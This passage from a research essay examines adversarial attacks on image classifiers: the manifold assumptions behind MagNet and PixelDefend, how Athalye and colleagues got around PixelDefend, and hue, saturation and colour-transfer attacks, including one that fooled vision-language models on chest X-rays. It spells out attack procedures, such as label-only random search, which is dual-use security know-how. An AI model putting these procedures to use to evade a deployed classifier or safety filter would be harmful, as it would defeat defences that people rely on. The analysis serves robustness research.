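Nobody knows the data-generating process, so Meng and Chen approximate $N_t$ by the union of existing natural datasets, such as MNIST and CIFAR. They presumably mean that these datasets are representative samples, since otherwise any new photograph would count as unnatural. Even so, the approximation defines natural images by their resemblance to collected data rather than by whether they could occur in the task.

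The second condition makes part of premise 2 true by definition. An image that occurs naturally is not an adversarial example, however badly the classifier does on it. So adversarial examples are always off the manifold in the sense that they are improbable for the task. But the detector depends on their pixel distance from natural images and their reconstruction error, and the definition implies nothing about either.

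### How the four properties come apart

Suppose a company trains a road-sign classifier only on daytime photographs. Night-time photographs are likely inputs for the task, but the training distribution does not cover them.

An image can also be improbable and very close to a natural one. If an attacker changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, the straight-line distance from the original is at most

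$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$$

By comparison, suppose a red car covers 400 of the 1,024 pixels in a photograph, and each of those pixels has red, green and blue values of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Turning the car blue changes them to (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and moves the image a distance of about 19.8, more than eleven times as far. But the new image may be close to a photograph of a similar blue car. Distance from the original is therefore a poor guide to how far an image is from the manifold, which depends on its distance from the nearest natural image.

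Li, Li and colleagues (2018) warn in *Security Matters*, a survey of attacks and defences, that inputs with low reconstruction error are not necessarily close to the manifold. Suppose all the training points for a linear autoencoder lie on the horizontal axis between 0 and 1, and the autoencoder has learned that axis. It has learned the direction in which the data vary but not how far they extend, so it reproduces the point (100, 0) perfectly, even though the nearest training point is at least 99 units away.

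Probability and distance are also different kinds of quantity. If natural images lay exactly on a thin surface, their density would be an amount per unit of surface area, while a model of all of pixel space gives an amount per unit of volume. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), a survey, points out that comparing the values of two such densities is not meaningful. A model that assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values avoids this problem, but we still cannot infer from a low probability how far an image is from the surface.

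### Six hard cases

The table applies the first three properties to images on which they are likely to disagree. The entries are judgements rather than measurements.

| Image | Could the task produce it? | Does the training distribution cover it? | Is it close in pixels to a natural image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green frog turned blue | Rarely | Probably not | Unclear |
| Red car turned blue, on a grey road | Yes | Yes | Probably |
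| Photograph under coloured light | Yes | Only if the dataset has such lighting | It is one |
| Uniform grey image | Hardly ever | Probably not | Only to very low-contrast ones |
| Natural photograph that the classifier gets wrong | Yes | Usually | It is one |
| Printed and rephotographed adversarial example | Disputed | Probably not | Probably |

Reconstruction error is left out because it depends on the trained autoencoder as well as the image. It is predictable only for ordinary photographs. Nearly all of these fall below the threshold because the defender set the threshold so that they would.

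Two images given the same colour shift can differ greatly in how natural they are, depending on their backgrounds. A colour shift adds the same amount to the hue of every pixel. Blue frogs exist, so a photograph of one is possible, but a shift that turns a green frog blue also turns the green leaves around it blue. Shifting a red car to blue leaves a grey road grey, and the result could pass for an ordinary photograph. If the car is instead surrounded by green grass and a blue sky, the same shift turns the grass red and the sky green.

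Coloured light produces real photographs with unusual colours, but its effect differs from a hue shift. A red lamp makes a white wall look red, whereas a hue shift alone leaves white and grey surfaces unchanged. Such photographs therefore do not show that every colour-shifted image is physically plausible. Meng and Chen's formula for scoring defences also has a gap for such photographs. It counts rejecting any image outside $N_t$ as correct, so a detector could reject every photograph taken under coloured light without lowering its score if the datasets contain none.

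The grey image contains no object, so people would answer $\bot$, but it is not especially far from a photograph in pixel space. If a photograph's values have a standard deviation of 0.25, its distance from a uniform grey image of the same average brightness is about 13.9. Replacing it with that grey image would move it a shorter distance than recolouring moved the car image.

Researchers disagree about whether a natural photograph that the classifier gets wrong is an adversarial example. Meng and Chen exclude it because such mistakes are traditionally considered test errors, and because an attacker would have to collect and label many photographs to find them. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), who introduced the colour-shift attack in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, count it as an adversarial example with zero perturbation.

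The exclusion makes sense for measuring what a defence adds to a classifier, but the argument about labour is weaker. On CIFAR-10, MagNet gets 13.2% of ordinary images wrong, and its detectors should account for at most 2.5 points of that. So it accepts and mislabels at least 10.7% of ordinary images, or about one in nine. An attacker who needs any one mistake could find it by trying a small set of images.

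Meng and Chen mention experiments in which many adversarial images still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed. They count these photographs as adversarial because the natural process for producing normal examples did not generate them. This criterion depends on an image's history, but $N_t$ is a set of images, and a detector receives only pixel values. If a photograph of a printed attack and an innocent photograph had the same pixels, no detector could tell them apart, and the formal definition would have to treat them alike.

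### Are colour-shifted images off the manifold?

Hosseini and Poovendran describe their colour-shifted images as "smooth and natural-looking", and their attack as a way of mapping an image into the space of natural images that the classifier gets wrong. They acknowledge that naturalness is a matter of degree. A large cut in saturation gives a grey picture and a large increase gives a garish one, so their method looks for the smallest change in saturation that fools the classifier. It puts no such limit on the change in hue.

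Their evidence for naturalness is the sample images. The objects in these images are easy to recognise, but that is a weaker property than looking natural. A person can recognise a frog among blue leaves and still find the photograph odd. The definition of $g_t$ doesn't capture this reaction, because the person must answer either "frog" or $\bot$.

Calling colour-shifted images simply on or off the manifold is therefore misleading. They fall outside the training distribution to varying degrees, from the car on the grey road, which is barely outside it, to green skies, which are far outside it. Some are also improbable for the task. Colour-shifted images can be far in pixel distance from their original photographs, but this doesn't mean they are far from every natural image. Their reconstruction error is a separate question because it depends on what the autoencoder has learned to copy.

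### How good is the evidence for low dimension?

All of this assumes that there is a manifold to be on or off. The main evidence is the low estimates of dimension from Pope and colleagues, such as 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10. If $T_j(x)$ is the distance from an image $x$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, their local estimate is

$$\hat{m}_k(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \ln \frac{T_k(x)}{T_j(x)}\right]^{-1}$$

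To get a figure for the whole dataset, they average the part inside the brackets over all images and then invert it.

With $k = 2$, the formula uses only the two nearest neighbours. If the second is typically about 4% further away than the first, the estimate is about 26 dimensions. If it is 0.8% further away, the estimate is about 128. In high dimensions, the estimate therefore depends on very small differences in distance, and measuring them takes a great many images.

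Some checks by Pope and colleagues suggest that the method underestimates the dimension when the true value is high. They generated images of dogs from 64 free inputs and then from 128, and the method estimated about 20 to 32 dimensions for both sets. This test is inconclusive because the number of inputs is only an upper limit on the true dimension. In a clearer test, they added noise to CIFAR-10 in 2,560 independent directions, which guarantees at least that many dimensions, but the estimates were only 136 to 197.

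Three other methods also gave differing estimates for CIFAR-10, of 7, 11 and 96 dimensions. One of them assigned more dimensions to MNIST digits than to CIFAR-100, which contains colour photographs in a hundred classes. Pope and colleagues take these results as reasons to prefer their own estimator, which did better on images known to have at most ten dimensions.

The figure of 26 is therefore better read as "at least a few dozen" than as a measurement. MagNet's argument could still hold if CIFAR-10 had several hundred dimensions, because natural images would leave most directions in pixel space unused.

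Another objection is that the manifold hypothesis may not hold across distant parts of an image. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) accepts that the hypothesis explains local patterns, citing a 2008 finding that 3 by 3 pixel patches of natural images cluster around a two-dimensional surface. But independent variables cannot satisfy the hypothesis, and pixels far apart may be nearly independent. The paper instead proposes a *Markov random field*, a model in which each pixel depends directly only on those around it. Under this model, the number of dimensions grows with the size of the image. If every 8 by 8 block could vary in five ways of its own, a 32 by 32 image would have 80 dimensions, and a 256 by 256 image would have 5,120.

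### One manifold or several

Other critics accept that images have few dimensions but reject the idea of a single surface. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, argue that a single manifold would have the same dimension everywhere, although an 8 can probably vary in more ways than a 1. They also expect gaps, because we can easily imagine deforming one handwritten 2 into another so that every stage is still a 2, but deforming a 2 into an 8 would produce shapes that are neither.

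They tested for gaps indirectly. A generator that turns random codes into images is a continuous function, and they proved that if the codes form one connected set, so do the images it can produce. A single generator therefore cannot match data that come in separate pieces, because it must also produce images between them. Using a separate generator for each class avoids this limitation.

Brown and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same total computation and scored the results by FID, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones (lower is better). Separate generators improved the score from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10. Splitting the data at random instead worsened the scores to 23.7 and 154.7, so the benefit did not come merely from having more networks. On photographs of house numbers, the differences were within the margin of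 error. On CIFAR-100, the separate generators did much worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to the small number of images per class.

They then applied the same dimension estimator as Pope and colleagues to each class separately. The estimates varied widely between classes in all six datasets except the house numbers.

The evidence for different dimensions is fairly direct, although it is subject to the estimator's weaknesses. The evidence for gaps is less direct, because classes joined by a few rare intermediate images would probably give similar scores, and a single class is easier to model in any case. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) nevertheless cites these results as evidence that many image datasets are more likely to lie on a union of manifolds. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) also describes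 real data as often lying on separate pieces of different dimension. Its analysis allows the manifold to have some thickness, in which case there is no sharp line between images on the manifold and images off it.

Gaps in the manifold would matter for MagNet because its autoencoders are continuous functions. The set of all possible pixel arrays is connected, so the set of an autoencoder's possible outputs must be too. An autoencoder that reproduces both 2s and 8s can therefore also output shapes in between, and a reformer may return one of these instead of a natural digit.

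### PixelDefend and the likelihood of adversarial examples

The best-known evidence for premise 2 comes from Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*. They asked whether adversarial examples are improbable under the training distribution, and estimated the probabilities with a PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. The probability of a whole image is the product of these predictions:

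$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

This makes the model very sensitive to small changes spread across an image. If a perturbation lowers each of the 3,072 factors by 1%, the product falls by a factor of more than ten trillion.

Song and colleagues trained the PixelCNN on unaltered CIFAR-10 images only. They then used four standard methods, as well as random noise, to attack a separate classifier that had 92% accuracy on ordinary test images. No pixel value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The PixelCNN tended to assign every kind of altered image a lower likelihood than ordinary images, typically by several orders of magnitude.

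To turn this into a detector, they ranked each input among the $N$ training images. If $T$ training images are no more likely than the input, its p-value is

$$p = \frac{T + 1}{N + 1}$$

An input more likely than only 499 of 50,000 training images has a p-value of 0.01, which is rare for an ordinary image. The p-values of ordinary test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected. The p-values of altered images were concentrated near 0, most clearly for random noise, the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version. The pattern was weaker for DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which make smaller changes.

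This supports premise 2 if "off the manifold" means outside the training distribution. It does not show that the images were far from natural photographs in pixel space, since each was within 1.74 of one.

The result for random noise also complicates the explanation that classifiers fail on these images because they are improbable, since improbability is evidently not enough to cause a mistake. The noisy images had low likelihoods too, but the classifier still got 87% of them right, compared with 0% of those from the iterative attack.

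Song and colleagues add that PixelCNN readily detects changes that make an image less likely, but not changes that make it more likely. The test therefore depends on the model assigning low likelihoods to unfamiliar images, which some models of this kind do not do.

### How PixelDefend failed as a defence

PixelDefend is a projection defence. Before classification, it replaces the image's values one at a time, each with the value within 16 levels of the original that is most probable under PixelCNN. Wiyatno and colleagues note that it resembles MagNet, except that a single model acts as both detector and reformer.

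On CIFAR-10, with attacks that changed pixel values by up to 8 levels, PixelDefend raised the classifier's accuracy under the strongest attack from 0% to 46%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 92% to 85%. Combining PixelDefend with adversarial training raised accuracy under the strongest attack to 70%, compared with 32% for the best network that had only adversarial training.

Those attacks targeted the classifier without the purification step. Song and colleagues argued that attacking the whole system would be hard, for several reasons. Purification has so many sequential steps that the gradient almost vanishes as it passes back through them. When they tried such an attack, it took about ten hours to produce 100 images, none of which fooled the system. They also argued that changes that make an image more probable have little to do with changes that make the classifier fail,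 because the two networks were trained separately.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got around the vanishing gradient with a simple approximation. A purified image is close to the input, so an attacker can compute gradients as if purification had changed nothing. At each step, the attacker

1. purifies the current image with the real PixelDefend,
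2. computes how to increase the classifier's loss at the purified image,
3. makes that change to the unpurified image.

The first step is essential, since Athalye and colleagues report that the attack was completely ineffective when they left the real purifier out of the calculation. When they included it, with the same limit of 8 levels, the attack reduced a classifier's accuracy from 95% on ordinary images to 9%. They also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust.

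This defeat counts mainly against premise 4, that an attacker cannot readily find a misclassified input that passes the defence. The earlier measurements still hold for the attacks that Song and colleagues used, none of which was designed to keep the likelihood high. Athalye and colleagues measured accuracy after purification, not likelihood, so their result does not show whether the new adversarial examples were also improbable. It does show that moving an image towards higher likelihood under a generative model does not always restore its correct label.

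## Hue and saturation shifts as an attack

MagNet and PixelDefend both treat an attack as a small disturbance that a defender can detect or remove. Hosseini and Poovendran's attack usually changes pixel values by a large amount and adds no noise. It shifts the hue of every pixel by one constant and the saturation by another, so the attacker chooses only two numbers. The attack cut the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier from 93.6% to 5.7%.

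### Hue, saturation and value

Image files usually describe a pixel by its red, green and blue values, $R$, $G$ and $B$. The HSV system describes the same pixel by three other numbers. *Hue* is a position on the colour wheel, with red at 0, green at one third, blue at two thirds and red again at 1. *Saturation* runs from 0 for grey to 1 for the most vivid version of a colour. *Value* is the largest of the three channels. If $C$ is the gap between the largest channel and the smallest, then

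$$V = \max(R, G, B), \qquad S = \frac{C}{V}$$

$$H = \frac{1}{6} \times \begin{cases} \frac{G - B}{C} \bmod 6 & \text{if red is largest} \\ \frac{B - R}{C} + 2 & \text{if green is largest} \\ \frac{R - G}{C} + 4 & \text{if blue is largest} \end{cases}$$

An orange-brown pixel with RGB values (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) has a value of 0.8, a saturation of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and a hue of about 0.056, which is between red and yellow but closer to red.

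Moving the hue by one third gives (0.2, 0.8, 0.4), a green. One third of the wheel is the distance from red to green and from green to blue, so each number moves to the next channel. The largest and smallest numbers stay the same, so value and saturation do too.

Lowering the saturation by 0.25 instead brings it to 0.5. The largest channel stays at 0.8, and the smallest rises to 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The middle channel stays a third of the way from the smallest to the largest, at about 0.53. The result, (0.8, 0.53, 0.4), is a paler brown.

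A grey pixel has three equal channels, so $C$ is zero and the pixel has no hue to shift. A hue shift therefore leaves MNIST digits unchanged, and MagNet's scores on them don't measure its robustness to this attack.

However, raising the saturation can colour a grey pixel. Software stores a hue even for grey pixels, usually 0, and the attack shifts that hue too. A hue shift of one third and a saturation increase of 0.25 turn the grey pixel (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) into the greenish (0.45, 0.6, 0.45). An MNIST classifier has only one input channel, so it could not receive the tint.

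Value also differs from how bright a colour looks. Pure yellow (1, 1, 0) and pure blue (0, 0, 1) both have a value of 1, though yellow looks much lighter.

### The search for a colour that fools the classifier

Hosseini and Poovendran start from *shape bias*, a finding in psychology that people name objects mainly by their shape. If so, a photograph should keep its label when its colours change. This assumption suits CIFAR-10, where none of the ten classes depends on colour, but is less safe on ImageNet, which has classes such as "green lizard".

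The attack leaves the value channel unchanged to preserve an object's structure, but value captures that structure only roughly. For example, a red car (RGB 0.8, 0.1, 0.1) in front of a blue wall (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) is invisible in the value channel because both have a value of 0.8. The car stays visible after a hue shift only because the shift moves the car and the wall by the same amount around the hue wheel. Giving every pixel its own random hue would also leave value unchanged, but the image would look noisy.

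Let $\delta_H$ and $\delta_S$ be the two constants and $F$ the classifier's label. The attacker's problem is

$$\min |\delta_S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} x_H^* = (x_H + \delta_H) \bmod 1 \\ x_S^* = \mathrm{clip}(x_S + \delta_S, 0, 1) \\ x_V^* = x_V \\ F(x^*) \neq F(x) \end{cases}$$

The first line wraps hue around the wheel, and the second cuts saturation off at 0 and 1. Hosseini and Poovendran solve the problem approximately by random search, with at most $N = 1{,}000$ trials per image. On trial $i$, counting from 0, the attacker

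1. draws $\delta_H$ at random from the whole colour wheel,
2. draws $\delta_S$ at random between $-i/N$ and $i/N$,
3. applies both shifts and stops if the classifier's label changes.

The first trial changes only the hue. After 100 trials the saturation can shift by up to 0.1 in either direction, and after 500 by up to 0.5. The search accepts the first successful image, which may not have the smallest possible saturation shift, but widening the range gradually makes a small shift more likely.

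The attacker needs only the classifier's predicted label, so anyone who can submit images and see the labels can run the search, which takes up to 1,000 queries per image. A defence that only disrupts the attacker's gradients, as PixelDefend did, does not hinder it.

### Results on three networks

Hosseini and Poovendran attacked three CIFAR-10 classifiers: VGG16, a standard convolutional network; the network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained; and a VGG16 trained on both original and colour-shifted images.

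| Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 93.6% | 5.7% | 94% |
| Adversarially trained network | 87.3% | 8.4% | 90% |
| VGG16 trained on colour-shifted images | 89.9% | 69.1% | 23% |

The first trial, a single random hue shift, fooled the standard VGG16 on more than 14% of images.

The attack is weaker when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. On images that VGG16 had classified correctly, it succeeded for 35.4% of the targets, an average of about 3.2 of the nine wrong classes per image. The attacker can adjust only two numbers, the hue shift and the saturation shift, which gives much less control than the 3,072 available in an attack on individual pixels.

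Training on colour-shifted images helped a great deal but did not solve the problem. The training images had random shifts, whereas the attacker tries up to 1,000 shifts until one works, so the network must classify the image correctly under every one. The network also lost 3.7 points of accuracy on ordinary images, perhaps because the training taught it to ignore colour, which is a useful clue. Hosseini and Poovendran add that such a network has not necessarily learned what makes a frog a frog, and is probably still vulnerable to other changes that preserve an object's identity.

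### Why resistance to small changes does not carry over

Adversarial training had exposed the network only to changes of at most 8 of 255 brightness levels per channel, or 0.031 on a 0-to-1 scale. Shifting the hue of the orange-brown pixel by one third changes its red channel by 0.6, about nineteen times that limit. The training objective does not constrain how the network labels such an image.

The limit allows that pixel a hue shift of at most about 0.0087, or 3 degrees of the 360-degree wheel, because near the original hue its green channel moves by 3.6 times the hue shift. Fewer than 2% of random hue shifts would be that small. The largest permitted saturation shift is about 0.04.

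On CIFAR-10, there is little sign that the network learned anything more general from its training, such as relying less on colour. A later result on ImageNet looks very different. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) ran the same attack, again with 1,000 trials, on a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with changes of up to 4 levels. It succeeded on only 14.2% of images.

Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of images. Fazlija and colleagues started with the few images in each class that the network labelled correctly with the most confidence, then removed any that looked edited. Hosseini and Poovendran used ordinary test images. The two experiments also differ in resolution, classes and network, so we cannot tell from them how much the training itself contributed. The CIFAR-10 result shows that a network that resists small changes can still fail almost completely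 against colour shifts, but the failure need not be that severe in other settings.

### Attacks that keep the colours plausible

Because a single hue shift often produces implausible colours, later attacks limit the colours in different ways.

*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) introduced ReColorAdv, an attack that applies one function to the colour of every pixel, so pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour. The attacker sets the function at a grid of points in colour space and interpolates between them. No colour may move by more than a fixed amount, and a penalty discourages moving similar colours in different directions. Laidlaw and Feizi mostly work in CIELUV, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see. They find the function by gradient descent, so the attacker needs more than the predicted label.

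ReColorAdv cut the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network from 92.2% to 3.0%. Networks trained against small pixel changes partly resisted it. One kept 50.6% accuracy, and another, trained with a method called TRADES, kept 59.2%. The network trained on ReColorAdv itself did worse than either, at 45.8%.

This partial resistance fits the arithmetic above. In its RGB version, ReColorAdv moves each channel by at most 0.1, about three times the usual limit rather than nineteen times. It is also closer to an ordinary pixel attack than it may seem, because the CIELUV grid has 16 × 32 × 32 points with three numbers each, or 49,152 numbers, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Without the smoothness penalty, an attacker could recolour many pixels almost independently.

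*ColorFool*, a 2020 attack by Shamsabadi and colleagues, chooses colour changes based on what the picture shows. It restricts the colours of sky, water, plants and people, because viewers notice when these look wrong. Other regions, such as a wall or a car, can change freely. The attack tries random colours within these limits until the classifier mislabels the picture.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, object that ColorFool depends on its designers' intuition about which regions are sensitive. Their own attack borrows colours from real photographs. They built a library with 20 realistic colour distributions for each of 150 kinds of thing, such as cars and mountains. The attacker divides the image into regions, picks a distribution for each kind of thing in it, and mixes them in proportion to area. A linear map then gives the image the mean and covariance of this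 mixture:

$$x' = T(x - \mu_x) + \mu_H, \qquad T \Sigma_x T^\top = \Sigma_H$$

Here $x$ is a pixel's colour, $\mu_x$ and $\Sigma_x$ are the mean and covariance of the image's colours, and $\mu_H$ and $\Sigma_H$ are those of the mixture. The attacker tries 50 mixtures on a substitute classifier, keeps the most damaging, and adjusts the matrix $T$ slightly to increase the damage. The attacker repeats this for ten rounds and uses the best result as the adversarial example.

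Yuan and colleagues say that this approximately gives each kind of thing its own realistic colours. However, the same matrix transforms every pixel, and nothing in the formula ensures that the colours chosen for grass end up on the grass, so the picture can still be unrealistic.

The table compares the attacks on ImageNet-style photographs by the classifiers' error rates, which include mistakes already made on unaltered images. The first two columns are for examples made using ResNet-18. The last column is an average over eleven defended classifiers, with examples made using another network, Inception-v3.

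| Attack | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | Eleven defended classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 11.4% | 16.3% |
| Hue and saturation shift | 93.4% | 46.9% | 38.1% |
| ReColorAdv | 98.6% | 39.9% | 22.8% |
| ColorFool | 93.0% | 27.8% | 34.8% |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.9% | 72.1% | 48.1% |

The simple hue and saturation shift transfers better here than ReColorAdv and ColorFool, which suggests that their restrictions on colour make them transfer less well. Natural Color Fool transfers best.

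Some of the eleven defences clean an image before classifying it, as MagNet's reformer does. These defences did not help against Natural Color Fool, whose examples fooled VGG-19 on 57.7% of images with no defence, 62.6% after JPEG compression, 66.2% after a neural purifier called NRP and 73.5% after a compression network called ComDefend. Much of the rise occurred because cleaning causes extra mistakes even on unaltered images. Yuan and colleagues inspected the cleaned images and found that cleaning had left the altered colours in place and damaged some details of the object. MagNet was not among the defences tested, and its response depends on what its autoencoders reproduce.

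### Removing colour altogether

Converting images to grey does not stop ReColorAdv. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a CIFAR-10 network on grey images, and the attack still cut its accuracy from 88.3% to 4.1%, because it can change lightness as well as colour.

Hue and saturation shifts also partly survive the usual conversion to greyscale, which takes a weighted sum of the channels, typically 0.299 of red, 0.587 of green and 0.114 of blue. Shifting the hue of the orange-brown pixel by one third changes its grey level from 0.50 to 0.58. Still, the conversion removed most of the attack's effect in the one relevant test. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, hue-and-saturation examples made with Inception-v3 fooled a grey-input VGG-19 on 33.6% of images, compared with an error rate of 26.7% on unaltered ones. They did not run their search against the grey-input classifier itself, and doing so could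 have raised its error rate further.

A classifier given only the value channel would be immune to this attack, which never changes that channel, but it would lose information it needs for ordinary images. Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021) found in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* that converting images to grey lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.7% to 86.3%. The attacker could also switch to changing brightness.

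### Do people take the images for real?

Hosseini and Poovendran used examples to support their claim that the images look natural, and Yuan and colleagues used an automated quality score. Fazlija and colleagues instead recruited 346 people to judge six attacks, after testing them for colour-blindness and understanding of the task. Each participant saw 50 real photographs and 50 adversarial ones from a single attack, one at a time, and rated each from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

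Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as imperceptible if its average rating was reliably within 0.2 points of the average for real photographs, and no attack came close. The table shows the three attacks that change colour. The third, cAdv, recolours parts of an image with a network built for colouring pictures.

| Attack | Success against the classifier | Average rating, adversarial | Average rating, real |
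|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |

The hue and saturation shift had the smallest gap of the three, but it was still about two points, ten times the margin. Natural Color Fool had the largest gap, and Fazlija and colleagues note that it often added very prominent colouring across the whole image. The other three attacks used diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The most convincing of them scored −0.52, compared with 0.59 for real photographs, and fooled the classifier only 8.1% of the time.

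These results contradict the claim that colour-shifted images pass as natural, at least when people are looking for edits. Participants had read instructions to mark unusual or unnatural colouring as a modification, with a greyscale picture as an example. People scrolling through photographs without those instructions might notice less. The classifier was also unusually hard to fool with the hue and saturation attack, so the search often had to continue to larger saturation shifts. Against a weaker classifier, the search would stop earlier and the pictures might look more natural.

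An adversarial example has to be recognisable but need not look natural, and the ratings do not measure whether people still recognised the objects. Neither Hosseini and Poovendran nor Fazlija and colleagues asked people to name the objects in the altered images. The evidence that the original labels still apply is therefore the sample pictures and the general finding about shape bias. This evidence seems enough to me for CIFAR-10's classes.

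Small colour changes can be hard to see. Aydin and colleagues left brightness unchanged and moved the colour channels slightly across the image, so that colours no longer lined up exactly with the objects. This fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier on 98.1% of sufficiently colourful images, or 88.8% when colours had to move by less than a pixel in either direction. In a small study with ten larger photographs, participants called the original and altered versions the same 77.5% of the time, compared with 87.0% for two identical images. This attack is much subtler than a hue shift, so its success does not show that large hue shifts are hard to see.

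Automated ratings of image quality were less reliable than human ratings. Natural Color Fool scored best of the six attacks on a combination of eight measures, although people rated its images the lowest. The vision-language model GPT-4o did better when Fazlija and colleagues gave it much the same instructions as the participants. It rated 89% of the hue-and-saturation images negatively and 96% of the real ones positively, so a machine can in principle detect hue-and-saturation attacks.

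### Colour changes and vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, learn from far more varied pictures than a CIFAR-10 classifier does, but their answers can still depend on colour when they should not.

*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 vision-language models with questions whose answers do not depend on colour. It shifted the hue of 493 images by 90, 180 or 270 degrees in the whole image, in the object the question was about, or in the largest unrelated region, making nine altered versions of each. Human reviewers discarded changes that looked unnatural or were barely visible. A model passed on an image only if it answered correctly for the original and all nine versions. The smallest model, LLaVA-OV-0.5B, passed on 38.7% of images, while InternVL2.5-26B passed on 83.0%.

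Those pass rates can't be converted directly into attack success rates, because a model also fails if it gets the original wrong. Testing nine fixed versions is also much weaker than searching over 1,000 shifts. But better models pass more often, which suggests that sensitivity to hue is not a fixed property of neural networks.

A November 2026 test found that newer models still have this problem. In *Mutual Colormap Dependence*, Vohra, Jiang and Xu (2026) showed models 64 chest X-rays in grey and in five colour schemes common in science, told them to ignore the colours, and asked whether each X-ray showed a particular condition. They asked three times per colour scheme and took the majority answer. They also asked repeatedly about the grey version to see how often answers changed by chance.

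On 29 of the 64 X-rays, at least one colour scheme changed the answer Claude Sonnet 4.6 had given for the grey image, compared with about 4 expected by chance. GPT-5.4's answer changed on 16, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its majority answer no more often than expected by chance, though a more sensitive test showed a small effect of colour. Qwen3-VL-235B often declined to answer when the image was coloured, and its accuracy fell from 54% to between 32% and 41%.

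Nobody searched for the most harmful colours, so this was not an attack. But counting an X-ray as overturned if any of five schemes changes the answer is a little like a search with five trials. The schemes also change contrast and brightness, so hue may not be the whole cause. *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (2026) isolates hue more directly. It finds that in CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space, changing only the colour of a displayed word moves the word's representation along a scale from unpleasant to pleasant.

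## Why an autoencoder accepts colour-shifted images

MagNet's detector rejects any image with a large reconstruction error, on the premise that this error shows how far the image is from natural images. But an autoencoder can have a small error on an image unlike anything in its training data, as long as the image differs from ordinary ones only in ways the autoencoder has learned to copy. Broad colour changes are probably of this kind, so MagNet may accept a hue-shifted image even when the shift changes the image far more than most of the attacks in Meng and Chen's tests did.

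### The linear case

A linear autoencoder shows the problem exactly. Training to minimise squared error gives it the same subspace as principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which the data vary most. These directions are the *principal components*. Suppose the data have an average of zero and the autoencoder keeps $d$ components. Let these be the columns of a matrix $V$. They have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so $V^\top V = I$, and the autoencoder's output is

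$$ae(x) = VV^\top x$$

Now move $x$ along the retained components by adding $Vc$, where $c$ lists how far to go along each one:

$$ae(x + Vc) = VV^\top x + V(V^\top V)c = ae(x) + Vc$$

The output moves by exactly as much as the input. Subtracting it from the input gives

$$(x + Vc) - ae(x + Vc) = x - ae(x)$$

The reconstruction error is therefore unchanged, whichever norm the detector uses, although the input has moved a distance of $\|c\|$.

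Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, use the same property to prove a stronger result. For any distance, some point with zero reconstruction error lies further than that from every training point. They find such a point by projecting the training data onto the subspace, then moving outwards along the subspace from the edge of the projected data.

For example, an autoencoder that has learned to reproduce the whole horizontal axis from training points between 0 and 1 has no reconstruction error at (100, 0). The point (0.5, 0.2) is about 0.2 from the training data but has an error of 0.2, so a detector based on reconstruction error would rank it as less normal than the distant point.

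Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, which limits how far an attacker can move an image, but the limit is large. For CIFAR-10, opposite corners of the cube of allowed pixel values are about 55 units apart, while changing every value by 8 of 255 brightness levels moves an image only 1.74 units.

### Non-linear autoencoders

Practical autoencoders are non-linear, but they can behave linearly outside their training data. Many use *ReLU* neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Bouman and Heskes explain that there may be no further neurons to switch on or off beyond the edge of the data. The network is then linear in that region and can keep reproducing points far from the training data.

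In experiments on small two-dimensional datasets, with 100 points from each cluster or curve, a ReLU autoencoder trained on a single cluster reproduced some points well outside it better than many points inside it. The same happened with points along a parabola. Autoencoders with sigmoid neurons, whose output levels off for very large or very small inputs, did not show this pattern. However, when the data formed two clusters, a sigmoid autoencoder also had low errors in a band between them.

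Meng and Chen used sigmoid neurons in MagNet's main autoencoders, so the ReLU results don't transfer directly to MagNet. But a colour shift doesn't give the autoencoder extreme values to handle, since the shifted pixels still lie between 0 and 1 and most of the new colours appear in ordinary photographs. The failure between clusters is more relevant because there the autoencoder reproduces a new combination of familiar features.

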